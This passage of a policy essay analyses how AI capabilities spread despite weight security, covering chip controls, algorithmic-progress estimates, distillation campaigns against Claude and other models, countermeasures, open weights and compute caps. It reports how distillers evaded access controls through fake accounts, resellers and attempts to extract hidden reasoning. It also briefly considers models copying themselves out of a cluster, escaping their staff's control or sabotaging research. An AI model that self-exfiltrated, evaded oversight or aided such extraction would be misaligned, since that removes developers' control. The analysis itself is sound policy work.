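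Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chip supply anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls. The Institute for Progress (IFP) adds that China can create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States sells, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Events in 2026 support IFP's point. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in January, and Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours.

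Large sales would also shrink the American lead immediately. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so those chips would more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Selling them to slow Huawei down would give Chinese developers the chips they lack now in exchange for an uncertain benefit later.

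The reply is convincing for the next few years. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, mainly because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and is unlikely to have its own before then. The objection becomes stronger after 2030, because Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits to make up for its older manufacturing methods. A developer can reasonably count on China being short of chips if it expects the dangerous period to end by 2030, but not if it expects to guard its models for decades.

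## How fast do algorithmic advances reach other developers?

A developer with far fewer chips than the leader can still catch up, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from less than twofold to sixtyfold or more. Secrecy could slow followers, but methods spread in several ways that are hard to block, and learning them six months late probably sets a follower back by less than six months.

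### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the reduction in compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If developers can match last year's best model with a third of the compute, that counts as threefold progress in a year. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because the measure also includes the effect of better training data.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the best-known estimate, about threefold a year. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. They started from an existing formula for how loss falls as models grow:

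loss ≈ A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the data. They assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it had more weights and more text, by the same percentage every year. The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pretraining, not later training such as teaching a model to reason step by step before it answers.

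Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, b is the quality of its methods, and ln is the natural logarithm. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to b, which rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. With an average k of 0.168, the yearly saving in compute is:

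e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The sixfold figure is uncertain because k comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. The first two generations imply savings of about fivefold and fourfold a year, while the third implies twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, progress could be anywhere from zero to fiftyfold a year.

A much higher estimate comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025, combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it identifies the first model to reach that level and every later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly reduction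 in the compute needed to reach that level. The median reduction was about 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with about a tenth of the training compute. If savings continued at that pace, the compute needed for the same performance would fall about fortyfold in a year.

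But a line fitted to a handful of models is easily distorted, since an inefficient first model can make an ordinary successor look like a breakthrough. MIRI's slopes ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The *Rosetta Stone* paper gives the extreme example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

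Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, suspected that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, explained most of MIRI's result. When the analyst excluded them, the average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16, so Shah withdrew that claim. He still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, but he agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up. MIRI's overall estimate is twentyfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between two and 200.

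The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and his co-authors tried to isolate improvements in methods. MIRI measured how cheaply anyone could match an existing model by any means, including training on an older model's answers. MIRI's figure is more relevant to a developer guarding its weights, but only part of it reflects methods that spread from one developer to another.

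It is hard to say how large that part is. Adding models known to be distilled lowered the central estimate in *Rosetta Stone* from sixfold to fivefold, so distillation does not obviously explain the fast rates. But companies often don't say whether they distilled a model, so some of the models counted as undistilled may have been distilled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold.

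### Do the gains depend on scale?

If new methods save compute only in very large training runs, a follower with few chips will benefit less from learning them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models and removing modern improvements from them. The improvements tested reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold in total. Even with generous allowances for improvements that could not be tested, the paper could account for less than a hundredfold reduction at small scale between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a reduction of about 22,000-fold over roughly the same period.

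They then compared two designs at several sizes: the LSTM, an older kind of language model, and the transformer, which largely replaced it after 2017. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that all the changes they considered together cut the compute needed 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that reduction comes from the switch to transformers and from a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text.

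Epoch AI points out that this is a long extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the budgets the results were extended to. But it is plausible that some designs benefit more from scale than others, and this would explain why measured progress looks so much faster than the small-scale experiments suggest.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. This protects a leader less than it seems to, because a follower only has to reach a capability that the leader already has. Methods that save the most compute at large scale also reduce the compute needed to copy the leader's large models. The experiments were also tiny by current standards. At 30 per cent of its peak speed, one H100 chip can perform 10^16 operations in about half a minute. A hundred could perform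 about 8 × 10^22 in a month, several times the paper's 2023 compute budget. A modest start-up or a well-funded criminal group can therefore already make good use of 2023 methods.

Scale matters more for how fast compute requirements will fall from now on. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for a series of ever larger modern transformers, the compute savings over LSTMs would grow by about 63 per cent a year, while the savings over simpler transformers would stay at twofold. Followers already use transformers and can't gain from that switch again, so historical rates may overstate how quickly the compute needed to match today's models will fall.

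A more recent experiment leaves out the switch to transformers. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations of the published training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared their test scores. Better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the whole period, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 1.57-fold a year, which is far below most other estimates. The experiment used at most 10^19 FLOP per run and excluded synthetic data, later stages of training and anything that companies kept secret. The result is perhaps best read as the part of progress that anyone could have had from public sources at small scale.

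### DeepSeek and the cost trend

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, performed nearly as well as the leading American models at a much lower reported cost. Early in 2025, many commentators concluded that export controls on chips had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

Amodei calls an improvement in methods a "compute multiplier". With a twofold multiplier, a developer can spend $5 million to get a coding test score that used to cost $10 million. In 2020 his team estimated that such improvements added up to about 1.68-fold a year, and by 2025 he guessed about fourfold. Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes him applying the fourfold rate to DeepSeek-V3. After a year, a model as good as the American ones should cost about a quarter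 as much. DeepSeek-V3 was somewhat worse, which he counted as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would be "totally normal".

His fourfold guess is close to the threefold estimate for pretraining and to another threefold estimate based on the price of using open models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares all three. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an improvement can affect the price of using a model without affecting the cost of training one, or the reverse.

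Amodei's argument is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek had overturned the economics of AI, but it is less reassuring for a plan that depends on secret methods. A company whose costs are on the trend must have methods about as good as those behind the trend, whether it read about them, copied them or invented them. Amodei saw the company's being Chinese as the new development. At the beginning of 2025, there was therefore already reason to doubt that methods spread slowly, at least to the most capable Chinese developer. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had thought of DeepSeek in those terms for more than a year.

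He concluded that export controls mattered more than ever. He argued that cheaper training does not lead companies to buy fewer chips, because they spend the savings on training smarter models. If two developers know the same methods, the one with more chips can train the better model. This supports chip controls, but it also means that American developers owe their lead more to hardware than to knowledge of better methods.

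### From the rate of progress to catch-up time

A simple formula shows how chips and methods combine. It is an illustration, not a published model. Suppose that the leader has just trained a model with L operations, and that a follower has R times less compute. The compute needed for this capability falls by a factor of g each year, the follower's compute grows by a factor of h each year, and new methods reach the follower after a delay of d years. After t years:

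compute the follower needs = L ÷ g^(t − d)

compute the follower has = (L ÷ R) × h^t

The follower catches up when the two are equal. Taking logarithms and solving for the time gives:

T = (ln R + d × ln g) ÷ (ln g + ln h)

The table shows T in months for R = 16, which is about the ratio of American to Chinese computing power that 80,000 Hours reports.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Follower's compute constant, no delay | Follower's compute triples yearly, no delay | Follower's compute triples yearly, six-month delay |
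|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| 6 | 19 | 11.5 | 15 |
| 16 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| 60 | 8 | 6 | 11 |

A six-month delay adds less than six months when the follower's compute is growing, because the follower keeps adding chips while it waits. At a sixfold growth rate, the delay adds less than four months.

Most of these figures are longer than the six- or seven-month lag that researchers have measured between Chinese and American models. One reason is that a national ratio overstates the disadvantage of a follower that concentrates its chips on a single training run. If the ratio for the run is 4 instead of 16, with g = 6, h = 3 and no delay, T is just under six months. Followers can also distil the leader's models, so they don't have to discover or learn everything themselves.

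Some of the difference may be measurement error, since unreleased models and training for benchmarks can both make the measured lag too short. Several combinations of these causes would fit the measured lag, so we cannot use it to determine which value of g is right.

The lowest estimates of algorithmic progress are hard to believe. At the 1.57-fold yearly rate that Patel and Han found, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need about six years to match the leader's current model if its compute stayed constant, and 21 months if its compute tripled yearly. Chinese developers have been much quicker, so they must be getting a large part of their gains from things the experiment left out, such as later stages of training, distillation and methods that help more at larger scale.

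### How methods travel

Publication is the quickest route, because a follower who reads a paper on the day it appears has no delay. Patel and Han could run their experiment because, for every year they studied, someone had published a new training recipe and a new collection of text. The leader can stop publishing its own findings, but it can't control universities, or competitors who gain from openness.

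Employees who leave a company can take unpublished findings with them. Bowman points out in *The Checklist* that a key finding may fit in a few sentences, which a departing employee will remember. The defences that protect weights do little to prevent this. RAND's strictest suggested limit for a terabyte of weights would let about 5 gigabytes out of the protected system each year, enough for millions of copies of a short note. A secret's value also depends little on its length. A finding that halves the compute for a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion would save $500 million.

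Some useful knowledge is harder to take to another developer. If better data accounts for most of the gains, as Patel and Han found for small models, some of a leader's advantage lies in datasets too large to memorise, which a company can guard much as it guards weights. An employee could still remember how the company chose and filtered the text, and a follower with enough engineers could use that to build its own version.

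Developers can rediscover an advance without a leak. The MIRI analysis notes that when one company shows that something works, others learn that it is possible and try to follow. Reasoning models are probably the clearest case. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although they cost more to run. Epoch AI observes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute.

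A hint about which methods the leader uses is especially valuable to a follower with few chips. A method that saves a lot of compute at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so Gundlach and colleagues expect developers to have trouble recognising such methods before they have spent heavily on compute. A follower that learns which of 50 ideas the leader adopted can skip testing the other 49. The leader might reveal its choice without publishing anything, for instance through whom it hires or how its product behaves.

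Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its architecture, including how many layers it has and whether it divides its work among specialised parts. The weights don't reveal the training text or the order in which the developer used it. In Patel and Han's results these mattered most, so a follower probably learns less from inspecting a model than from a good technical report.

Spies can obtain whatever the other routes miss. The former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 had taken thousands of pages of trade secrets, which could include the failed experiments and small practical details that papers leave out. People would also still remember what they had learned, even if developers adopted the isolated buildings and travel restrictions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered.

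### What secrecy could achieve, and what it would cost

Secrecy can delay the spread of algorithmic advances for a while. A company can tell fewer employees about its best methods, keep the details off ordinary computers and pay those who know them enough to stay. In the example with g = 6 and h = 3, a six-month delay raises catch-up time from 11.5 to 15 months, or by about 30%. The longer lead could matter a great deal if the developer used it for safety work or to give defenders early access to the model.

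Longer delays help the leader less than the formula suggests, because followers also do their own research. Suppose that none of the leader's new methods ever reached the follower, but the follower's own work cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. The follower would still catch up in about 15 months, so the leader would gain almost nothing by keeping a method secret for two years instead of six months.

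Keeping methods secret also makes safety research harder. Outside researchers who want to know why a model deceives its users, or whether its written reasoning reflects its actual reasoning, often need to know how the company trained it. Inside the company, strict rules about who may know what could separate safety staff from the people running the training. Bowman's plan for Anthropic depends on both secrecy and safety researchers who understand the newest models.

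A sensible compromise would be to publish safety findings and withhold those that mainly save compute. This works for many results, but some methods both improve safety and save compute. A better filter for training text, for example, might remove instructions for making pathogens and also make the model more capable. A company would have to decide case by case whether to publish such methods, and it would have a commercial incentive to keep them secret.

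Secrecy has already made progress harder to measure. Epoch AI says too little information is public about the compute used in later training to estimate a trend. MIRI left o1 out of its analysis because nobody outside OpenAI has a good estimate of the model's training compute. Governments that set compute thresholds and companies that plan around a two-year lead need to know how quickly the compute required for a dangerous capability is falling, but developers hold most of the evidence.

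### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that do much of the research could change both the rate of algorithmic progress and how long advances take to reach other developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says AI may automate algorithm design fairly early because that work is mostly intellectual and done on computers. It warns that the compute needed for a given capability could then fall very quickly.

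How quickly algorithmic advances reach other developers depends partly on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of the point at which progress would keep accelerating without more chips. Epoch says several of them understate the chance of acceleration because they assume only threefold yearly progress, but that they also ignore methods that work only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute. Automated researchers might then produce good ideas that nobody could use until someone built a bigger cluster. However, the paper adds that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large scale because companies were spending on large-scale training. A developer short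 of chips would have a reason to look for methods that work at smaller scale.

A data shortage could also slow progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would delay the acceleration without stopping it. Patel and Han report a remark by Greenblatt that helps explain why: much of the past improvement in training text came from trying different selections and testing the results, which is the kind of work automated researchers could do well.

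Secrecy becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. In the table, a six-month delay adds 20 per cent to catch-up time when the yearly fall is threefold and about 74 per cent when it is sixtyfold. If methods improved fast enough, catch-up time would depend almost entirely on the delay, because the newest methods would make up for nearly any shortage of chips.

Automating research could lengthen the delay before algorithmic advances reach other developers. If AI systems make most of a company's discoveries, fewer employees need to understand them, so fewer can take that knowledge with them when they leave. The research records would sit inside a guarded cluster. But the staff responsible for checking the research for sabotage would also understand less of it. And a thief who stole the weights of the model that did the research would gain the ability to rediscover the methods it found.

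Developers behind the leader will have automated researchers too, perhaps six months later, and will already know that the leader's results are possible. Their systems could test hundreds of guesses about how the leader got those results, although a shortage of chips would limit how many they could test at large scale.

Speeding up the leader also does not make today's capabilities safer. Suppose automated research takes a company from seven months ahead of its nearest rival to three years ahead. Its newest model may then be far beyond anyone else's, but a rival that wants only today's capabilities, such as expert help with a pathogen, will still reach them at its own pace.

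## Can capabilities spread through paid access or open release?

Capabilities can spread through paid access and open release even if the original model's weights stay secure. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train an imitation, and American developers and officials spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. The imitation is usually worse than the original and takes time to build, but if its developer publishes its weights, anyone can keep a copy permanently.

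### How distillation works

In the technical sense, distillation means training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to each possible next word. Customers of a commercial model normally see only finished text, so they use a cruder method. They write many questions, collect the teacher's answers, discard the bad ones and train the student to produce the rest. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, treats this as one kind of synthetic data. He thinks synthetic data is arguably the most useful tool researchers have for everyday improvements.

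The teacher can also grade answers and write tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes accounts that had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Some distillers have the teacher write tens of thousands of these tasks.

Distillation is often legitimate. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate, and academics often distil commercial models for research. Developers object when rivals distil their models in breach of the terms of use.

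Some skills transfer much better than others. Lambert thinks a developer gains most in areas where it has no full training process of its own. In early 2026, Claude's outputs were especially useful for training other models in agentic work, because no other model quite matched it there. Distillation helps less with skills that come from large-scale reinforcement learning, since the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts, and generating those takes most of the compute. Training on another model's answers can even make a model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

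The student model also needs strong basic capabilities of its own. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguishes pretraining, which builds a model's basic capabilities, from post-training, which refines how it does specific tasks. He expects measures against distillation to affect post-training and limits on computing power to affect pretraining. Distillation is therefore most useful to companies that can already train large models.

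Weight security doesn't prevent any of this, because a company has to send out its model's answers to earn money. Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. At about 4 bytes a token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes of text, as much data as a large file of weights. RAND's limits on outgoing data are meant to stop a thief from moving that much, but this text went out as ordinary responses to thousands of accounts.

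### What developers and American agencies allege

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated more than 13 million of them and DeepSeek about 150,000. In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to generate another 28.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

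Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI reported that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. The claims deserve some weight because both companies can see their own logs. But outsiders can't check them, and both companies compete with the labs they accuse.

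On 8 September the American government made the accusation itself, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (quoted in Caixin Global, 2026).

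SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the advisory's operational details. Distillers bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that charge a fraction of the official price and hide their customers' identities. StepFun pooled its employees' subscriptions and spread the work among them. MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

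The evidence for the advisory's broader claims is weaker. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. The agencies also dismissed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 as misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Yet most of the models they list as DeepSeek's targets, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out months after V3's release in December 2024, so answers from those models can only have helped later versions.

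### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Within days Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He alleged that the company had built an internal platform to switch quickly between access methods and avoid detection. The agencies repeated the claim about Fable in September.

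Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist, analysed K3's answers and found that it introduced itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This suggests that K3's training data contained text from Claude, but a developer can pick up such text from the public web without running a campaign. The answers also don't show whether the text came from Fable or an older Claude model.

Given the timing, it is hard to see how Fable could account for most of K3's ability. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claims that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, before Fable had been available long enough to contribute much. Nobody has verified that, but the known dates also left Moonshot little time to use Fable. The Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to take Fable offline for 18 days, and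 service resumed only about two weeks before K3's release. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers late in post-training, and it could have distilled older Claude models well before that.

Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Even if that is true, Moonshot could also have used distillation, since a developer can improve a model's architecture and its training data at the same time. China's commerce ministry called the American threats of sanctions "AI hegemonism", said they had no factual or legal basis and promised countermeasures, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the dispute as an extension of older American complaints about stolen intellectual property, and predicts that it will lead to controls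 aimed more directly at models and algorithms.

### How much of the progress does distillation explain?

The most detailed independent assessment is Lambert's, from February. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model, but that the amounts Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve post-training. For comparison, his own team used a 20-billion-token dataset for one stage of training Olmo 3. He still did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as months of lead. But he was working from 16 million exchanges, and Anthropic's September figure is about 12 times higher.

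Later events suggest that distillation has a larger effect. In late November, people familiar with Z.AI and Moonshot told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies. Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly for this reason. Losing access to distillation should not have delayed the companies if it had contributed little.

But the sources are anonymous, and both companies also face a shortage of chips. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has required many data centres outside the United States to get a licence before they provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s. American law had previously allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to lengthen to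 a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 in November by building on an existing model.

Distillation probably saves the leading Chinese developers months of post-training work, but it can't explain how they became able to train strong models.

### What a few months are worth

In a July post on open-weight models on Anthropic's website, Amodei argued that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch, and so lets China partly evade the controls on chips. In his view, distillation cannot give China capabilities equal or superior to America's, but it can shrink the American lead to a few months.

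The claim that a distiller can't overtake its teacher is plausible as a rule of thumb, because the distiller learns from a model that already exists while the leader is working on the next one. Lambert considers overtaking unlikely but not impossible. He notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from Opus. A follower can also combine lessons from several teachers with its own research.

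If Amodei is right, weight security can delay a company able to distil by only a few months. A company that steals the weights has the model at once, while a distiller needs time to collect answers and train on them, and ends up with a somewhat worse model. Collection can begin almost immediately, as MiniMax showed when it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If the whole process takes four months, a leader that starts selling its model the day it finishes training has a four-month lead over the distiller, and a leader that first keeps the model private for three months has a seven-month lead. Good security makes the private period possible, but it no longer delays the distiller once sales begin.

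That is a problem for any plan that needs more time than this for safety work. Amodei says building defences against weaponised pandemic viruses would take several years at best.

However, a follower that depends on distillation would soon run out of better answers to learn from if American companies stopped improving their models. American officials who describe distillation as the core of Chinese development therefore have less reason to fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. The fear makes more sense if Chinese companies can make most of their progress alone, but then a crackdown on distillation would do less to preserve the American lead.

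### What the countermeasures cost customers

Detection has to start with groups of accounts. The average fake account in the Alibaba campaign made about 1,150 exchanges. If the campaign lasted three months, that was about 13 a day, which any busy customer might make. Anthropic therefore looks for many accounts that send similar prompts, share payment methods and are active at the same times. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

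Detectors are likely to make mistakes because honest users do many of the same things as distillers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that each common method for extracting a model's reasoning also has benign uses. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90 per cent of distillers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million accounts, it would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92 per cent of the flagged accounts would be innocent. Closing them all would be unacceptable, and checking each one by hand would mean reading many customers' private material.

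The agencies recommend that developers lower the quality of their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them, for example by reducing the depth of reasoning. Secrecy stops a distiller from simply moving to another account, but it also means that a wrongly suspected customer gets worse answers and doesn't know to complain. Now that the advisory is public, any heavy user may wonder whether this is happening to them. The agencies do say that developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes.

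Some developers also hide the model's written reasoning from all users, because such reasoning is particularly good data for training other models. Lambert thinks fear of distillation is the likely reason Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, which prominent early research had relied on. People distilling models have responded by asking them to reconstruct the steps behind an answer.

Stricter access rules burden small customers more than large ones. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it has tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes because distillers often posed as these groups. Students and new firms may struggle to prove who they are, which a large company can do easily.

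Distillers blocked by one provider can move to another, so it helps when providers share information. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began exchanging data on copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum in April. The agencies want cloud platforms and resellers to take part as well, but they did not specify who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have. Customers would have to accept that competitors would share details of suspicious accounts.

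Withholding a model is the surest defence. A developer could stop selling API access and offer the model only in its own products, although StepFun's pooled subscriptions show that distillers can use those too. It could also limit the model to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or use it only internally. Each step costs revenue and shuts out legitimate users, including people who would use the model to find and fix security flaws. Lambert doubts that any leading company will stop selling API access soon.

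Legal penalties would burden honest users less, but existing law covers distillation poorly. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. LawAI, a research group, doubts that trade secret law applies either, because distillers receive the same kind of answers as legitimate users. It thinks the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full private reasoning. OpenAI has reported disrupting an attempt to do that, and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. The Treasury has threatened sanctions, which would hurt companies that need American suppliers or banks but would not remove what their models have already learned.

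### Open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding an older model with similar abilities does little to keep those abilities from spreading. Moonshot promised to publish K3's full weights on 27 July. For someone who wants coding ability at the level of Opus 4.8, downloading K3 is much easier than breaking into Anthropic. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at 4 bits each the file is about 1.4 terabytes. Holding it in memory would take at least 18 H100s, which a criminal group could rent. Anthropic would still have reasons to guard Opus 4.8, since a similar coding score doesn't imply similar ability in biology, and the weights could help a competitor.

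Distillation makes this more likely. Anthropic warns that a model distilled without permission is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the distilled model's developer then publishes it, people can use a capability that Anthropic sold under supervision without being supervised.

On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging policymakers not to restrict downloadable models prematurely, according to The State of AI. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the companies argue that closed models are not inherently safe, because thieves can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They say that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", while open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The companies also warn against confusing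 legitimate distillation with misappropriation.

Their argument about points of failure is a good argument against depending on two or three companies. It is a weaker reply to worries about proliferation, because publishing a dangerous capability is certain to spread it, and a theft only may. The letter's case is strongest for models that can't do much harm, and Amodei agrees with it about those. In his July post he called them a public good and denied that Anthropic had ever advocated banning open weights. But he disputed the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects broad access to help attackers more, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine programme takes much longer.

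Export controls can do little about published weights. The United States could forbid an American company to publish a model, but not a Chinese company in Beijing, and no government can recall the file once people around the world have downloaded it. Semafor's technology editor argued in *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* that "you can't stop software at the border" and should strengthen your own defences instead. Amodei notes that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not help either, because the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses. Chip controls work indirectly, by making it harder for a foreign developer to train a dangerous model that it might then publish.

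Amodei would instead require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He concedes that the tests would be effective only if they were global and China's government took part. He thinks it might, since China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons. An international compute cap would also need China's cooperation.

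## What does a compute cap restrain that secure weights do not?

A compute cap limits the developer that is furthest ahead, while weight security lets that developer keep training larger models. A cap can therefore reduce dangers from the leader itself, such as losing control of a model or misusing it. It does little to protect existing models, and it weakens every year as training methods improve and need less compute. It also works only if states can catch each other cheating.

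### Five dangers compared

The table assumes that the security works, and that rivals obey a cap set below the dangerous level of compute.

| Danger | What secure weights do | What a compute cap does |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by criminals | Stop most attempts with existing methods | Leaves nothing above the ceiling to steal, except models trained earlier |
| Theft by a state | Stop most attempts at SL5, which no leading developer claims to have reached | The same as for criminals |
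| A rival's own training run | Nothing directly, though guarding methods may slow the rival | Forbids the run |
| Loss of control at the leading developer | Make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Limits how capable the developer's models become |
| Misuse by the leader or its government | Almost nothing | Limits the power of the models they could misuse |

Loss of control is the clearest example of the difference. A developer that keeps its weights in an SL5 cluster could still have its models do AI research there, using each one to build a more capable successor. The developer might keep out every thief and still end up with a system its own staff can't control. A compute cap would stop that sequence at some point, unless the automated researchers found ways to make much better models with the same compute.

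Neither measure does much to prevent misuse of the models that a cap permits. A government could use a fairly modest model for mass surveillance, for example. Enforcing a cap would also give governments new powers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers proposed in their draft treaty. They consider the current path worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

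### Two proposals for a cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that draws on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. Two proposals from 2025 include specific limits and methods for governments to enforce them.

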